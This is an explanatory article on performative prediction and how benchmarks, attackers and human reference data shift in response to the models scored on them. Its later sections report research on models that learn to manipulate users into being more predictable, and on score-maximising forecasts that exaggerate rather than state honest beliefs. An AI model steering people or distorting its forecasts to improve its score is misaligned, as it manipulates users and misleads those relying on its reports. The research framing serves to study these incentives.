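# Performative prediction as a model of benchmarks that change in response to models

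## Background: when a model changes the data it is scored on

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory about models whose use changes the data they predict. If a bank predicts that an applicant will default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a navigation service sends drivers down an empty road, the road fills up. The theory dates from 2020, and its standard examples come from lending, traffic and recommendation. An AI benchmark, which is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, can also change because of the models that people run on it. Results about banks may not carry over to benchmarks, so each result has to be checked separately.

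### The ordinary case, and how it breaks

The builders of a benchmark start from some population of cases, say the arithmetic problems that a twelve-year-old might meet, and take a sample. Each case z pairs an input x with a correct answer y. The distribution D describes how often each kind of case turns up. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) puts a number on how badly a model does on case z, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The average loss is the risk:

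R(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer, the risk is the share of cases the model gets wrong. A model that misses 130 of 1,000 sampled items has an estimated risk of 0.13.

Almost every use of such a score depends on D not changing. People compare 0.13 with another model's 0.10 because both models were scored on the same distribution. They pick the model with the lower risk today because they expect it to have the lower risk tomorrow. The tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) calls this set-up a "static description of the world".

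Now suppose the data distribution depends on the model. Model A misses 13% of the items, and the organisers replace the ones that were easy for it. A year later, Model B misses 20% of the new set. B may well be the better model, because the two error rates come from different tests. Choosing a model by its past score also becomes doubtful, since the model that did best on the old data influences the new data and may do badly on it.

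Three kinds of reaction matter most for benchmarks. First, a benchmark's curator, the person or organisation that decides which items it contains, can replace easy items with harder ones after looking at the models' results, as a teacher might after the whole class gets a question right. Second, attackers adapt. Spammers reword whatever the mail filter catches, so next month's test messages include some written to get past this month's filter. Third, models can influence the human reference data, the answers or judgements by people that serve as the standard of correctness. If a translator starts from a machine's draft and the finished text then serves as the "human" translation, part of the standard comes from the machine.

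An adversarial attack alters an input as little as possible to change a model's output. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) already count such attacks as a case of performative prediction in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They also warn against treating the field as Goodhart's law under a new name. In its popular form, that law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It fits the spammer example, but in the translator and congested-road examples the data change even though nobody is gaming anything.

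### Morgenstern's objection

The worry that a prediction can change what it predicts is older than machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 book that economic forecasting was impossible. As Leonard (2010) recounts in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, Morgenstern thought economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical inference, and the mechanisms behind prices too irregular for prediction. He also argued that forecasts would fail even with perfect data, because consumers hear an economist's prediction and adjust to it, which makes it false, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on the stars.

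Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes Morgenstern's claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all. This reasoning can go on indefinitely, and Morgenstern thought a forecaster facing a whole public was in an even worse position.

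A prediction can also make itself come true. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", used it in 1948 to describe a bank run, in which depositors who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Patomäki points out in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* that one forecast can have both self-fulfilling and self-defeating effects. A credible forecast of higher inflation may push wage demands up and also prompt the central bank to act against inflation.

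### The reply of 1954

Two 1954 papers responded to the claim that social prediction is impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reads both as responses to the literature Merton started. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that Simon credited Friedrich Hayek with drawing his attention to the problem.

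The argument begins by distinguishing a private prediction from a public one, which people can react to. In an election, let p be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and let F(p) be the share the candidate gets after voters have read the forecast. The forecast comes true if F(p) = p, so the question is whether such a p exists.

A vote share lies between 0 and 1, so the gap F(p) − p cannot be negative when the forecast p is 0 and cannot be positive when p is 1. If F is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then the gap is continuous too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere. At that point, p\*, the published forecast is exactly right. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's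 fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used.

For example, suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and voters who favour underdogs take away half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. Then F(p) = 0.85 − 0.5p. If a pollster publishes the private figure of 60%, the candidate gets 55%. If the pollster could rerun the election and publish 55%, the result would be 57.5%, and publishing that would give 56.25%. The chain that Morgenstern called endless converges to about 56.7%, so a pollster who published that figure at the start would predict the result correctly.

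However, the proof shows only that p\* exists. To pick p\* in advance, the forecaster has to know F, including how far people will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera objects that a forecaster may never find this out. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) studied a market economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

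Continuity is also a real restriction. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, no forecast comes true, and a forecaster who keeps publishing the last outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's 1995 view that smooth reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result rarely applies. Benchmarks give some reason to take this view seriously, because the response jumps if a curator deletes an item as soon as models pass it 90% of the time.

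The forecaster can get around the jump by tossing a coin and publishing either 0.49 or 0.51. The outcome is then 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so forecasts and outcomes both average one half. But the forecasts hardly vary while the outcomes swing between 0 and 1, so the forecasts are useless as a guide. Perdomo proved a far more general version. With randomised forecasts and bounded outcomes, a learner can efficiently find public predictions that agree with outcomes on average, even across many subgroups, without assuming continuity. In some cases, however, those predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. Good average agreement is therefore not enough to show that a model is good when the data react to it.

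Economists built on the 1954 papers, most famously in John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations. The problem came back in the 1970s, when Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control, and Robert Lucas argued that a change of policy alters the relationships that economists' models had estimated. Very little of this reached machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) says that machine learning theory continued to assume that predictions could not affect the data-generating process.

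### The framework of 2020

In *Performative Prediction* (2020, revised 2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues made one change to the standard theory, replacing the fixed distribution D with a distribution map D(θ). The map gives the distribution of cases that appears once someone deploys the model with parameters θ. For a benchmark, "deploys" can also mean "tests", since curators and attackers may react to a published result before the model has any users.

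In an invented example, developers score a model on how closely the length of its summaries matches the length of summaries that people write. The parameter θ is the length of the model's summaries in words. Without the model, people's summaries average 100 words, with a variance of 100. People who read the model's summaries pick up its habits, and each word in the model's length adds 0.2 words to the average length of theirs. D(θ) is therefore the distribution of human summary lengths, with mean 100 + 0.2θ, and θ = 0 represents the time before the model. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic use a mathematical model of this form, without the story about summaries, in their simulations.

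The risk R(θ, D) keeps its old meaning, the average loss of model θ on data from D. What is new is the performative risk:

R(θ, D(θ)) = the average loss of model θ on the data that θ itself brings about

The parameters now appear twice, once because the model gives the answers and once because it shapes the questions or the reference answers. In this example, the loss is the squared difference in length. A developer who fits the model to the old data chooses θ = 100 and measures a loss of 100, which is the variance in length among human writers. After deployment, people write 120 words on average. The model is 20 words short, so its loss rises to 100 + 20² = 500, even though the model has not changed.

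How strongly the data react is the business of the sensitivity, ε. To define it one needs a distance between distributions, and Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth, with more earth where cases are more common. Turning one heap into the other means carrying earth about, and the cost of a load is its amount times how far it travels. Moving a tenth of the probability from 100-word summaries to 120-word summaries costs 0.1 × 20 = 2. The Wasserstein distance W is the cost of the cheapest plan that does the whole job. A map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

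W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. In plain words, similar models bring about similar data, and ε caps how much the data can move per unit of change in the model. In the summaries example, lengthening the model's output by one word shifts the whole heap by 0.2 words, so ε = 0.2. With ε = 0 the data ignore the model and the ordinary benchmark is back.

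If a fixed model's loss changes by at most L when a case moves by one unit, then its average loss on two distributions differs by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. A small ε therefore limits how much a change of deployed model can shift the score of a third, unchanged model. This is harder to apply to benchmarks because most test items, unlike word counts, have no natural distance between them. Someone has to decide how far apart two exam questions or two attacks are before ε has a value, and the theory takes that decision as given.

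The last piece is repeated retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization. The developer collects the data that the current model θₜ has brought about, fits the best model to them, deploys it, and starts again:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest R(θ, D(θₜ))

Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model led to. In the example, the developer's model goes from 100 words to 120, 124 and 124.8, and settles at 125. At that length the model matches the human average, so fitting it again returns the same model. The theory calls this property performative stability and distinguishes it from optimality, which is the lowest possible performative risk. The loss at 125 is 100, the same as the first developer measured before release, so the score does not show that human summaries have become a quarter longer.

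The resemblance to the pollster's 56.7% is not a coincidence, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several ways in which performative prediction goes beyond the economists' earlier framework. The model may come from a limited family that contains no perfect predictor, even when predictions are kept private. The reaction can change the inputs as well as the outcomes, which is needed to model a benchmark with new items or adapting attackers. The influence also comes from many individual predictions, whereas the economists considered one central forecast for everybody.

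The basic theory assumes that the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must give the same distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the environment reacts to each model "as if it were the first model deployed". This is tolerable for drivers choosing a route, since yesterday's traffic jam has cleared by morning. It is especially doubtful for a benchmark, where it would mean that redeploying an old spam filter makes spammers forget every trick they have learned since, and that retesting an old model brings back the questions its successors had pushed out. Later versions of the theory let the data depend on past models too. The basic version also leaves out changes that would have happened regardless of which model was deployed, such as a new school syllabus or a shift in the topics people write about.

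## Describing how a benchmark reacts to the models it scores

Dynamic benchmarks are designed to change in response to models. Developers fit models to the current data, annotators look for cases that those models get wrong, and the organisers add these cases to the next version. Researchers proposed dynamic benchmarks as an alternative to fixed test sets. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the 2020 framework who has also worked on the theory of dynamic benchmarks, discusses common complaints about fixed test sets in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), including that they narrow the aims of research and that competition over them invites gaming. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group describes the aim as a benchmark that gets harder as models improve, but reports that progress can still stall after a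 few rounds.

In performative prediction, the distribution map D(θ) gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The organisers of a dynamic benchmark have chosen to have such a map, whereas no navigation service decided that drivers should jam the empty road it recommended. But the organisers don't necessarily know what their map is. Someone has to make several decisions to define D(θ) before the theory can be applied.

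### What goes into the map

The parameters θ may belong to one model or to the best model in the field. Perdomo and colleagues had a single developer in mind, which suits a company that tests its own spam filter. A public benchmark has many entrants. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) uses one fitting step to represent their collective effort, so θ is the classifier the field arrives at in that round.

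The best model may come from a different company each year and have a different architecture, in which case the distance ‖θ − θ′‖ between two sets of parameters is not meaningful. Models can instead be described by what they do. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a version of the theory, by Mofakhami and co-authors, in which two models that give the same answers always produce the same data. The distance between two models on a benchmark could then be the share of items they answer differently.

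Next comes who refits the model, and on what. In the main design that Shirali and colleagues analyse, the participants refit the classifier each round on the starting data mixed with every error found so far:

Dₜ₊₁ = a mixture of D₀ and the error cases of models 0, 1, …, t

Here D₀ is the starting distribution. The mixture keeps the errors of every past model, so the next test depends on all of those models and not only on the latest θ. A plain distribution map therefore does not describe this benchmark exactly, though it would if the organisers discarded the older errors each time.

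The people who react may see the model's weights, its answers or only its score. The basic theory lets the data depend on the exact value of θ, as if everyone could read the weights. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote Izzo and co-authors as saying that this is unlikely unless the population "consists mostly of data scientists". A curator who can see the answers can pick out the items that a model failed. A curator who sees only the score must choose the same next test for any two models that score 87%, even if their mistakes are quite different. Spammers usually fall between these cases, since they can send trial messages and guess how the filter works from which ones arrive.

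The speed of a reaction matters because the theory assumes that the reaction is complete before anyone refits the model. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, but loan applicants can take years to work out what a bank rewards. For a benchmark, the length of the reaction matters relative to the time between rounds. If attackers need three months to adapt and the developer retests every month, most of the scores come from tests against attackers who are still learning.

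The last entry is whether the reaction alters the questions, the correct answers or both. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term "outcome performativity" for the case where only the correct answers change. The opposite case is strategic classification, the most common model of gaming, in which people alter the inputs and the correct answers stay as they were. Each person with original input x submits

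the x′ that maximises u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

where u is the benefit of submitting x′ to model θ and c is the cost of changing x into x′. Say that getting a message past the filter is worth 1 to a spammer and changing a word costs 0.2. The spammer will then change up to four words, and will give up on messages that need six. D(θ) consists of ordinary mail plus spam reworded in this way, and the reworded spam is still spam.

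For a curator who replaces easy items, one can borrow another map from the survey. In the original version, bank customers whom the model rejects swap some of their features for those of other customers. For a benchmark, let the curator discard every item that the model solves and draw a replacement at random from the same large pool. If p(z) is how often item z appeared before, then its new frequency is

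p(z) × (1 − g(z) + C)

where g(z) is 1 if the model solves z and 0 if not, and C is the share of items it solves. Take a model that misses 13% of the items. All the missed items stay, and 13% of the replacements are also too hard for it, so it now misses 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.13, or about 24%. The same model on the same pool has almost doubled its error rate.

The table fills in the entries for three cases. The spam filter is an invented example. The image tagger comes from Taori and Hashimoto (2023). *Data Feedback Loops* describes a model trained on images from the internet. Some users let the model tag their new pictures, others tag by hand, and the developer later collects both kinds of tagged pictures to update the model. Taori and Hashimoto studied training data, but the same tags could also serve as the answer key of a test.

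| | New items: Shirali and colleagues | Attackers: a spam filter | Reference data: Taori and Hashimoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What θ is | The field's latest classifier | The filter now in use | The tagger now in use |
| Who refits it, on what | All participants together, on the starting data plus all errors found so far | The filter's developer, on last month's mail | The tagger's developer, on newly collected pictures and tags |
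| Who reacts | Annotators | Spammers | People who post pictures |
| What they see | The classifier's answers | Which messages get through | The tags it gives their pictures |
| How fast | Once per round | Within the month | Bit by bit, until the next collection |
| What changes | Questions | Questions | Mainly the correct answers |

Filling in the table is much easier than measuring the distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded such a map from real deployments. Experiments in the field use invented distributions, or real datasets with a simulated reaction added. Past versions of a benchmark do give a few real points on its map, but only for models that somebody tested. Nobody can observe which items the curator would have written if a different model had won in 2023.

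### Which way the data move

Data can move towards a model's predictions or away from them. In Hardt (2026), *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them longer. Traffic forecasts move the data away from the predictions. Hardt writes the average outcome as a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, plus a feedback coefficient b times the model's prediction. The coefficient is positive for the videos and negative for the traffic.

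Human reference data tend to have a positive b. In the tagging example, suppose a quarter of the new tags come from the model and each update uses only the new pictures. The new "correct" tag is then, on average, three quarters human judgement and one quarter the model's last answer, so b = 0.25. A translator who starts from a machine's draft also makes b positive, and its size depends on how much of the draft the translator keeps.

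Curators and attackers tend to push the other way, because they look for what the model does badly. A negative b does not always describe this correctly. Hardt proved that if the reaction changes only how often each kind of case appears, and no kind disappears, then the best answer to each case stays the same, and so does a refitted model that is flexible enough to treat every case separately. For example, adding harder arithmetic questions does not change the answer to 7 × 8. A curator can therefore lower a model's score without changing the fitted answers.

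Real models cannot treat every case separately, and their developers have limited time, so for these reactions b has to describe something other than the answer to a question. For the spam filter, b could describe the weight given to a telltale phrase. The more weight the phrase carries, the more spammers avoid it and the less useful it is to the next filter, so b is negative. For the curator, b could describe the hours that developers spend on arithmetic. If good arithmetic results lead the curator to drop arithmetic items, developers will have reason to spend fewer hours on it next year.

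The sign of b depends on which number we pick. If the filter blocks every message with more links than a set limit, spammers will stay just under it, and the best new limit will be lower. A low limit thus leads to a lower one, so b is positive even though the spammers are as hostile as before.

Both directions can also occur together. Hardt's theory allows b to differ from case to case, so a translation benchmark could have references that drift towards the machine's style while its curator keeps adding sentences that the machine gets wrong. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies the worst case for learning about a population from a sample, in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the wider population negates them. The paper illustrates its results with data on job training. For a benchmark, this worst case would mean that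 a model looks better and better on references written by its own users while everyone else moves away from it.

### A benchmark with one number

The simplest reacting benchmark has a single question, and the answer is a number. The model answers f. In the next round, the correct answer is

s + b·f

where s is the part that does not depend on the model. Hardt's results cover this case directly, with squared error as the loss.

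Suppose the question is how many minutes of delay a certain road will have, and drivers see the model's answer. If the model predicts no delay, everyone takes the road and the delay is 10 minutes, so s = 10. Each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by half a minute, so b = −0.5.

The developer starts with f = 0 and sees a delay of 10 minutes. The refitted model predicts 10, which deters some drivers, and the delay is only 5. The next model predicts 5, and the delay is 7.5. The predictions after that are 7.5, 6.25, 6.875 and so on, alternately too high and too low, and they converge to about 6.67.

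The end point is the answer that comes true when the model gives it. Setting f = s + b·f gives

f = s / (1 − b) = 10 / 1.5 ≈ 6.67

Each round multiplies the distance to this point by b, so here it halves and changes sign. The pollster's problem in the last section had the same form, with s = 0.85 and b = −0.5, as did the summaries, with s = 100 and b = 0.2.

With b = +0.5 and the same s, the answers are 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, rising without swings toward 20, which is twice s. A model that answers 20 is exactly right, as is a model that answers 6.67 when b is −0.5, although s, the part of the correct answer that doesn't depend on the model, is 10 in both cases. If b is −1 or lower, the swings don't die out.

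Hardt shows that a developer who does not know b can calculate it from three successive answers by dividing the second change by the first. In the road example, the answers 0, 10 and 5 give (5 − 10) / (10 − 0) = −0.5. This works only if s and b stay constant across the three answers.

### Where the fit is loose

Repeated retraining assumes that each new model is the best fit to the latest data. Many benchmarks are meant to prevent this by keeping test items out of training. Such a benchmark can still have a distribution map, because a curator can react to a model that never trained on the test, and the performative risk is still defined. But the results about where retraining ends up do not automatically apply. They are more likely to apply if developers train on last year's released items, or build several versions of a model and publish the one with the best score.

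Often nobody outside the company knows which of these has happened. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that shares the book's title, Hardt points out that evaluators neither know nor control what data a language model has seen, so a worse model may win because it "simply crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before scoring it. This would also make it easier to describe a benchmark that reacts to models, because the evaluator would know who refits the models and on what data.

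Performative prediction describes curators even less well. Perdomo and colleagues assume a fixed distribution map, but curators change how they update a benchmark when they read criticism, run out of money for annotators, or decide that it should cover medicine. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, annotators only look for the model's errors and find all of them, which the paper calls an idealisation. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a way to represent a curator's other reasons for changing the benchmark. It treats the data in each round as partly a reaction to the model and partly an outside change, in proportions set by a weight between 0 and 1 that may vary. A curator's decision to add medical questions belongs in the outside part, unless it was a reaction to models becoming too good at law.

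Developers also react to the benchmark, in pursuit of their own aims. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies developers who shift their investments to suit a leaderboard based on people's preferences, and notes that this reverses the usual direction, in which people adapt to a deployed model. The paper also cites work by Chen and co-authors on whether a benchmark still ranks models by their underlying quality once developers tune them for it. D(θ) describes only how the test responds to models, so it leaves out how developers respond to the test. The basic theory assumes that a developer minimises the loss on the latest data. Modelling a company that would rather win a popular leaderboard than do well on an obscure one requires a different refitting rule.

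## Choosing the goal: a stable model, the lowest loss, or ability on a fixed task

Organisers who know how their benchmark reacts to models still have to decide which model should rank first. They might want the model that remains the best after the data have reacted to it, the model that ends up with the lowest loss, or the most able model regardless of how the test has changed. These can be different models on a benchmark that reacts, although they are the same model on an ordinary one.

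### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues define two goals. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ = the θ with the lowest R(θ, D(θₛ))

and a model θₒ is performatively optimal if

θₒ = the θ with the lowest R(θ, D(θ))

To test whether a model is stable, we compare it with other models on the data that results from its deployment. To test whether it is optimal, we score each model on the data that would result from that model's own deployment. An optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but neither property implies the other. Sometimes an optimal model exists but a stable one does not. In the earlier example, where the outcome jumps so that no forecast comes true, no forecast is stable, but a forecast of exactly one half has the lowest possible squared loss, 0.25.

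A developer can check stability by fitting the best model to the current data and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Optimality is much harder to check because it depends on data that nobody has. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, stability is a property of a single model, whereas a claim of optimality involves every other model and the data each would have produced. The organisers of a benchmark can fit challengers to this year's items and see if any beats this year's winner, but they can't score each challenger on the test it would have led to.

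At a stable point, the developer sees no reason in the data to change the model, even if a much better one exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an extreme example in which the average outcome always equals the prediction. Every model is then stable, so the developer can't use stability to choose between them. Something similar would happen to a benchmark if the people who write its reference answers copied the model's.

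### A coin that follows the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a visible mark X, which is +1 or −1. The model announces a chance of heads of ½ + θX, and the real chance is

½ + μX + εθX

μ is how much the mark matters by itself, and ε is how strongly the coin follows the forecast. In this example, ε equals both the sensitivity of the distribution map and the feedback coefficient b. Let μ and ε both be 0.2.

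The two marks mirror each other, so we only need to work through X = +1. If the deployed model is φ, the real chance of heads is 0.5 + m, where m = 0.2 + 0.2φ. A model θ that announces 0.5 + θ then has an average squared loss of

R(θ, D(φ)) = (θ − m)² + (0.25 − m²)

The first bracket is the gap between the announced chance and the real one. The second is the variance of the toss, which remains even when the forecast is perfect. This variance is largest for a fair coin and shrinks as the coin becomes more lopsided.

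Before any model is deployed, φ = 0 and m = 0.2, so the best fit is θ = 0.2. We can call this the static model. A stable model has to match the coin that it brings about, so θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. For the optimal model we set φ = θ, and the loss becomes

R(θ, D(θ)) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

This loss is lowest at θ = 1/3, where its slope, −0.4 + 1.2θ, is zero. In general, the stable model is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε). On the original data, m stays at 0.2, so the loss is 0.25 − 0.4θ + θ².

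| | Static | Stable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Announced chance of heads | 70% | 75% | 83.3% |
| Real chance after the announcement | 74% | 75% | 76.7% |
| Squared gap between the two | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Variance of the toss | 0.1924 | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Loss on the data it brings about | 0.194 | 0.1875 | 0.183 |
| Loss on the original data | 0.210 | 0.2125 | 0.228 |

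The ranking of the three models on the original data is the reverse of their ranking on the data each model brings about. The optimal model is also the least accurate of the three about its own coin, since it predicts 83.3% when the real chance is 76.7%. It still has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, because its too-high prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

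*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect more generally, using the same split between error and variance. Minimising performative risk pushes predictions towards the extremes when outcomes follow the predictions, and away from the extremes when outcomes move against them. With b = −0.2, the stable model of our coin is θ = 0.167 and the optimal one is θ = 0.143. The optimal model understates the chance of heads because a higher forecast would make the coin fairer and so harder to predict.

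### Learning and steering

There are thus two ways to get a low performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by taking the current model φ and a possible replacement θ:

R(θ, D(θ)) = R(θ, D(φ)) + [R(θ, D(θ)) − R(θ, D(φ))]

The term R(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's loss on the current data, and lowering it is learning in the ordinary sense. The bracket is the change in that loss once the data have reacted to the new model, and lowering it is steering. If we start from the original coin, the static model's loss of 0.194 is the sum of a learning term of 0.210 and a steering term of −0.016. For the optimal model, the two terms are 0.228 and −0.044.

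Suppose the developer has deployed the stable model and considers replacing it with the optimal one. On the current data, the optimal model has a higher loss than the stable one, 0.194 against 0.1875. Its loss falls to 0.183 only after it is deployed and the coin shifts. A developer who repeatedly retrains never makes this switch, because they choose each model by its loss on the current data.

The same trade-off limits how far apart the two models can be. Let d be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the current data by at least γd²/2, where γ is the loss function's strong convexity, a measure of how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best fit. Steering can win back at most Lεd, since the data move by at most εd and each unit of movement changes the loss by at most L. The move can only pay off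 if Lεd is at least γd²/2, and therefore

d ≤ 2Lε/γ

Perdomo and colleagues proved this bound for every pair of stable and optimal models. In the coin example, γ is 2, and L is 1 as long as the announced chances stay between 0 and 1. The bound is then 0.2, while the actual distance between the two models is 0.083. A better training algorithm would not remove this distance, which *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes as an intrinsic property of such problems.

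The proof doesn't cover most benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the choice between stability and optimality hardly matters when a benchmark reacts only weakly to models. A loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one is not strongly convex, so there is no γ to put into the formula. Calculating L or ε would also require a distance between test items.

### How far from optimal a stable model can be

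Even where the bound applies, it may be too loose to be useful. Miller and colleagues constructed a problem in which the outcome z always equals εθ and the loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ²

Here β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how fast its slope in θ changes as the data change. Substituting z = εθ gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.6 and θ between −10 and 10, the performative risk is −0.1θ². The only stable model, θ = 0, is also the worst, with a risk of 0. The best models, θ = 10 and θ = −10, have a risk of −10. If θ can go up to 100, the gap in risk between the stable model and the best one grows to 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit as the range widens. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.6 each round, so it moves steadily towards the worst model. The distance bound doesn't help here, because it allows a distance of 12 when no model is more than 10 from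 the stable one.

Miller and colleagues therefore asked when a developer could minimise performative risk directly. This is much easier if the risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, because a developer who keeps making small improvements then cannot get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. A convex loss does not guarantee this, since the data move as well. They proved that the performative risk is convex if

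ε ≤ γ/(2β)

and the distribution map also satisfies a condition called mixture dominance. Take any two models and the model halfway between them. Mixture dominance requires that the data brought about by the halfway model are no harder, for any fixed model, than an equal mixture of the data brought about by the other two. The same must hold for every other weighting. The limit on ε is half the value below which retraining is sure to settle, and the example above shows that it cannot be raised in general.

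If the model only shifts or stretches the data in proportion to θ, the performative risk can be convex however strong the reaction ε is. Stable models can still be poor. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the outcomes average μ whatever the model does, but their standard deviation is εθ, so higher predictions make outcomes more variable. The stable model is θ = μ for every ε, while the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 + ε²). With μ = 10 and ε = 1, the stable model predicts 10, while the optimal one predicts 5 and has half the loss.

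They also compared methods on a credit-scoring simulator in which loan applicants alter their features to suit the bank's model. Even at an ε of 0.0001, methods that aimed for the optimum reached clearly higher accuracy than retraining did. The most efficient method deployed randomly chosen models to learn how applicants react, then searched for the best model on simulated data. It needed a few thousand samples, while a method based on trial and error had not fully converged after a million. A bank might be able to run such an experiment. On a public benchmark with one round a year, it would mean publishing randomly chosen models for years to learn how curators and attackers respond.

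### When models learn to steer

A developer can unintentionally train a model that steers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, and revealed if the training method would tend to teach the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

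To find out which training methods reveal the incentive, they built a simple test. The model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next step and becomes easy to predict. The model can therefore accept a larger error now to make its task easier later. Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour. It became common when they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Selection between learners was enough to produce the behaviour without changing the loss function, because learners that had made their own future task easier scored better and were copied.

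In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy and also changed users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping. It keeps moving learners between copies of the environment, so if one learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit. This mostly worked in the simple tests, but not in the news simulation.

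None of this work studied benchmarks, but similar selection could occur there. If developers copy whatever topped last year's leaderboard, the field as a whole could select for models that make the next test easier. The effect may be weaker on a shared benchmark, because an easier test helps every entrant, much as context swapping gives the benefit to another learner. Steering the test gives a developer an advantage over its rivals only when the test becomes easier for its own models in particular, for instance because the reference translations have drifted towards their style.

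The problem also arises with careful scoring. Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the highest expected score. Negative squared loss is one example. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the forecast influences the outcome. It defines a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is released. Under a strictly proper rule, where only an honest forecast gets the highest expected score, honesty in this sense is the same as performative stability.

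They proved that under every strictly proper rule there are situations in which the only honest forecast does not get the best score, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. For squared loss, they also found that the best-scoring forecast's error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from an even split. The optimal model of our coin reaches this limit. Its forecast is 33.3 points from 50%, and it exaggerates by a fifth of that, or 6.7 points.

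With two possible outcomes, some scoring rules can make the forecast's error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is bounded. But these rules penalize a small error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random reactions with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.100 from the true probabilities. These were toy problems with linear reactions, so the result is weak evidence about any real forecaster.

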